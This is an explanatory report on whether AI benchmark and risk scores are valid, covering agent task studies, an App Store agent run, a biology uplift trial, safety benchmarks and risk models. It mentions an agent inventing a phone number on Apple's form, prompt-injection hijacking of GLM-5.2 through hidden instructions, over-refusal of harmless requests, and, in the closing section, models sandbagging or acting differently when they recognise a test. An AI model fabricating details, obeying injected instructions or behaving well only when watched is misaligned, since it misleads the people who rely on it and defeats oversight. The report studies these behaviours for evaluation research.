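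The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 66%, even if the agents were no better. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may account for some of the improvement.

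OpenAI's figures show that its agents often need help with real research tasks, including short ones. The figures don't show how much METR's time horizon overstates what Mythos Preview could do, because Mythos Preview did none of these tasks.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose studying a few long, realistic tasks in depth, an approach they call open-world evaluation. An agent typically works for days on a task that involves live services or real users. The researchers may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing. They judge the run mainly by reading logs of the agent's actions.

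In the first experiment of their project, CRUX, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and a scaffold called OpenClaw. The researchers chose a simple app because they wanted to study the steps coding benchmarks leave out, such as obtaining certificates, publishing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's forms. They told the agent that it was being evaluated.

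The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. A benchmark that allowed no help would probably have recorded a failure.

The logs also showed problems that a passing score would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so acceptance by a real institution is not always a demanding criterion.

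The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The logs also show that, partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being asked, which cut its costs from $35 an hour to $3.

One successful run shows that the agent can do the task but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, since even an agent with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. A single run is also a poor way to compare agents. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, a single run of each will put the better agent ahead 40% of the time, put the worse one ahead 10% of the time, and produce a tie the other 50%.

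The researchers also have to decide which obstacles are unrelated to the ability under test, and if they count too many, the agent can look more independent than it was. The test is hard to repeat later because the live services will have changed and the agent may find a description of the first run online.

Evaluators could check scores against such tasks by running several models on them several times each. Running five models ten times each would cost about $50,000 if every run cost as much as the first. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut that cost by a factor of ten, but experts would still have to review every run.

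METR has also added more open-ended tasks to its tests, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that success at coding does not carry over easily to work that requires judgment. But because every model failed the task, the result can't show whether a capability score ranks the models correctly.

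### Too high, or in the wrong order?

A score can overstate how well models will do at work but still rank them correctly. An evaluator can correct this by recalibrating the score against results from the work itself. A score can also rank models wrongly. Recalibrating with a single curve for all models can't correct the ranking, and a buyer who relies on the score will choose the wrong model.

METR's patch study is good evidence of the first error, at least for models from 2024 and 2025 that wrote patches without feedback. The size of the gap probably depends on the work, so a company using AI for other kinds of programming would need to measure its own.

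There is much less evidence about whether scores rank models in the right order. In METR's study, the maintainers' decisions and the tests showed broadly similar progress from one Anthropic model to the next. But maintainers might rank GPT-5 below Anthropic models with similar test scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), yet METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

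The study was too small to settle this. If each model were tested on different problems, an evaluator would need about 1,100 patches per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between merge rates of 20% and 25%, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems. Comparing models on the same problems would reduce the number needed, but the study's 95 problems would probably still be too few. METR says its results are not a reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

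The purchasing agency can reasonably use large differences in scores to make a shortlist. To choose between models with similar scores, it should have its own staff judge the models' work on the same past cases, without knowing which model did the work.

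## Can a risk score be validated when the harm is rare?

The purchasing agency can check a capability score against its own past cases, but a regulator has few or no past cases for checking a risk score, because the worst harms, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, are very rare or have never happened. Evaluators can still test parts of a risk score, but those tests support narrower claims than the word "risk" suggests.

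### What a risk score combines

The risk from an AI system depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, who has access to it, which safeguards hold, and how much harm follows if they fail. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, means covers its capabilities, motive covers how it behaves in tests designed to tempt it, and opportunity covers its permissions and how closely people monitor it.

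A capability score measures only what a model can do. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar cyber scores, but GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so attackers can run it privately and remove its safeguards. CAISI reports that, with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. A safeguard score based only on the malicious requests would have made the safeguards look effective.

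Capability is also a poor predictor of what a model tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, had one of the strongest tendencies towards unsafe behaviour.

Some scores measure the safeguards rather than the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect safety scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores can help someone assess the public service, but they don't measure what the models would do if someone got past the filters.

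Averaging these parts can hide a dangerous one. Suppose an attacker gets useful help only if the model is able to give it and the safeguards fail:

| System | Model is able to help | Safeguards fail | Average | Attacker gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The average rates the systems as equal, although B helps attackers nearly three times as often. If someone publishes a way around all the safeguards, A becomes the more dangerous system, with a 90% chance of helping. An evaluator who needs one number should multiply the two parts, but also publish them separately so others can see what would happen if one changed.

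### No events in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and sees no harmful events. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 1%, or 10,000 events in a million uses. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without an event.

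These trials also can't show whether a risk score is calibrated. Suppose one score implies a rate of one in a million and another implies a rate 100 times higher, one in ten thousand. The chance of seeing no events in 300 trials is 99.97% under the first and 97% under the second, so seeing none barely helps to tell which score is right.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the trials, and attackers will look for different ones. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of the publicly available attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds than the American closed models did. From the first result alone, someone might have concluded that the model was nearly impossible to hijack.

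### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Since evaluators can't observe the harm itself, they use evidence that comes progressively closer to it.

| Evidence | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | whether the model has relevant knowledge and can solve short problems | whether anyone could act on its answers |
| Simulated operations | whether the model can carry out many connected steps | whether it would succeed against real targets |
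| Human trials | whether people do better with the model than without it | whether other people or newer models would do better still |
| Incidents | whether someone has caused harm with a model | how many attempts failed or went unnoticed |

The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of assessment that go beyond benchmarks. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that most attackers lack, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. This works only if the experts have chosen the right skill. A threat simulation covers a larger part of the attack, so it depends less on that choice, but it costs more.

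UK AISI tests long attacks in simulated networks called cyber ranges, and the results can be used to check scores built from shorter tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse relative to other models on a range than on the institute's separate, shorter tasks, so a score based only on those tasks would have overestimated its ability to carry out a long attack.

However, the ranges are a limited criterion. The newer version of Mythos Preview has already completed both, so they can't distinguish it from a stronger model. Two networks are also a very small sample of those that attackers might target. And if nobody is defending a simulated network, a model's success there doesn't show that it could get past an alert security team.

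Incidents are the most direct evidence but the hardest to interpret. A rise in reported attacks may mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that investigators have become better at spotting AI involvement. As in medicine, a high score can also prompt action that prevents the predicted harm, such as a developer adding strong safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

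The best evidence on whether AI models help novices with laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

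The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI models either making success much less likely or raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

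The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

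Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but this is weaker evidence than the count implies because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint. Overall, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

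The trial provides little evidence about today's models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. They were also novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Skilled biologists might benefit more because they would notice wrong answers and know what to ask next. However, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face.

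The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not whether safeguards would have stopped them. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, but the trial found no large benefit in the laboratory. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as an estimate of how much a model helps novices.

The trial can't show whether models with higher scores help people more, because participants could use any model from three developers. To validate a risk score this way, researchers would need to assign people to models with different scores. Delaney and colleagues mention an Anthropic trial that comes closer to this. In that trial, people worked on virology protocols with a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, with Opus 4.6, or without AI.

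### Safety scores that follow capability

Many benchmarks test whether models behave safely, but a high score may only mean that a model is capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this by extracting the first principal component from 12 capability benchmarks and comparing it with models' safety scores. These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

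| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
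| Sycophancy | not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

A developer could raise its scores on the first three just by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". A high correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark wrong, since users benefit if stronger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions. But someone who already knows a model's capability score learns little more from such a benchmark.

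The negative correlations may matter more for a risk score. In this sample, stronger models tended to agree with the user more, and averaging sycophancy scores with TruthfulQA scores would have hidden much of that pattern. The exact figures may not hold for frontier models, because the 26 chat models are now old and varied greatly in size, and a wide range of sizes tends to make correlations stronger.

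Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined newer benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether recorded agent sessions were unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe sessions the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe session. Because 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe, it gets:

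$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.690$$

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which distinguished safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent. The constant answer would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe sessions.

AgentHarm has the opposite weakness. It measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and refusals don't directly affect the score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the best safety score of the 18 that Wang and colleagues compared. It may have refused many tasks, or tried them and failed. If it tried and failed, a more capable successor with the same tendencies would complete more of them.

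Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with outside measures, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to get around their safeguards. This is good evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, but not that it measures safety in general. The 95% interval for this correlation is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

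Small samples can easily produce a spurious correlation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe sessions on R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off. The correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Three factors behind eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines more systematically what safety benchmarks have in common. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks, which had 5,067 usable items in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data.

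A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers call the first of the three "refusal strictness". Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard. The other two factors, "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", are each based on two benchmarks. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors, so the third is less certain.

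These factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are graded. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as graders, while both benchmarks in the contextual harm group use simple text matching. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect with shared answer formats. Regrading every response with the same grader would show how much of the factor structure remains.

The results still give a strong reason not to average the eight scores. Refusing more requests raises a model's scores on some benchmarks and lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard, so the average depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the evaluator included. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging makes the combined score more consistent but not necessarily a good measure of safety, because the reversal also rewards models for refusing harmless requests.

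The researchers also tested whether a few items could replace the full benchmarks. In each of 20 rounds, they used 75% of the models to choose items and the rest to test them, splitting the models at random, not by family. For refusal strictness, 25 chosen items had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For contextual harm, the errors were almost the same (0.065 and 0.067). The researchers say that recovering a benchmark score from fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

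### From benchmark scores to probabilities

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate actual harm from benchmark results. Their pilot used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They showed cybersecurity experts five challenges of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if that challenge were the hardest its AI model could solve.

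The experts started from forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance without AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models available at the time and at 40–65% with models that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, their estimates differed widely, and the researchers excluded responses from two experts who had misunderstood the question.

By the end of 2025, the best score on Cybench was 82%, so models were approaching the level in the experts' last estimate. But that doesn't help check the estimate, because nobody knows how many criminal groups have tried to create malware with AI and failed.

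Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, each model calculates:

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage from a successful attack. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.

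Multiplying the four factors makes the estimates very uncertain. If each factor is typically off by 2x and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by about 4x. If all four errors go in the same direction, it will be off by 16x. This is a real possibility, since an expert who overestimates AI's usefulness to attackers may overestimate all four factors.

The estimates have had some checks. One expert reviewed each scenario's baseline without AI, and nine experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models as simulated experts and had a person check the models' estimates for implausible values. In the scenario that both estimated, the language models' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their estimates of attackers, attempts and losses were often lower. These checks can catch careless mistakes,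 but agreement between estimators doesn't show that they are right. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

A better check would test each factor separately. For example, researchers could publish dated predictions of how many times companies will detect a certain kind of attack next year and how many of the attacks will succeed, then compare them with security firms' records. Unlike the worst attacks, these outcomes are common enough to count.

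### Deciding when a model is too dangerous

Many developers have published safety frameworks for making decisions based on test results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological weapons. A comparison with an earlier safe model may be enough to show that a weaker model is safe. Stronger models get more demanding assessments, and a model that may have one of the specified capabilities needs safeguards, further assessment or both.

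Developers can make two kinds of error. If they wrongly conclude that a model is dangerous, they delay it or add safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. If they wrongly conclude that it is safe, they may release something that helps people cause serious harm. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *c* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *h* the cost of failing to add necessary ones. Safeguards are worthwhile if:

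$$p\,h > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1%. A model can therefore need safeguards even if it is probably not dangerous.

Developers and evaluators often say instead that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab said it could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. That statement is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%. It depends on the limits of the evidence as well as on the model. If Hong and colleagues had recruited only 50 people, they could have ruled out even less about the same AI models.

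The phrase also affects developers' incentives. A developer has a reason to run better tests if it must add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, but a reason to test less if it must add them only after someone proves the danger. Evaluators could make the phrase more useful by adding a rough probability and saying what evidence would change it.

Evaluators can at least check whether quick tests agree with more thorough ones. However, developers usually run the thorough tests only on models that look dangerous on the quick tests, so their records show false alarms but not the dangerous models that the quick tests missed. To find those, developers would sometimes have to run the thorough tests on models that passed the quick ones.

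### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence is weaker if models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might refuse harmful requests more often, avoid misconduct, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging). More trials of the same kind won't help. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises all 300 trials as tests, then 300 trials without a harmful event put no upper limit on how often it would cause harm in ordinary use.

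*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a way to detect some of this behaviour. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. They then looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this method caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model was cautious only on some questions. It missed most of the runs in which a model was cautious on every question, because such a model looks like a stricter one. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised the detection rate to 94–97%.

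These models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch. The comparison with earlier results also works only if the model behaved normally in the earlier test. Developers could compare test results with monitored records of ordinary use, particularly for common behaviour such as refusals. For the rarest harms, those records would contain too few events, as the tests do.
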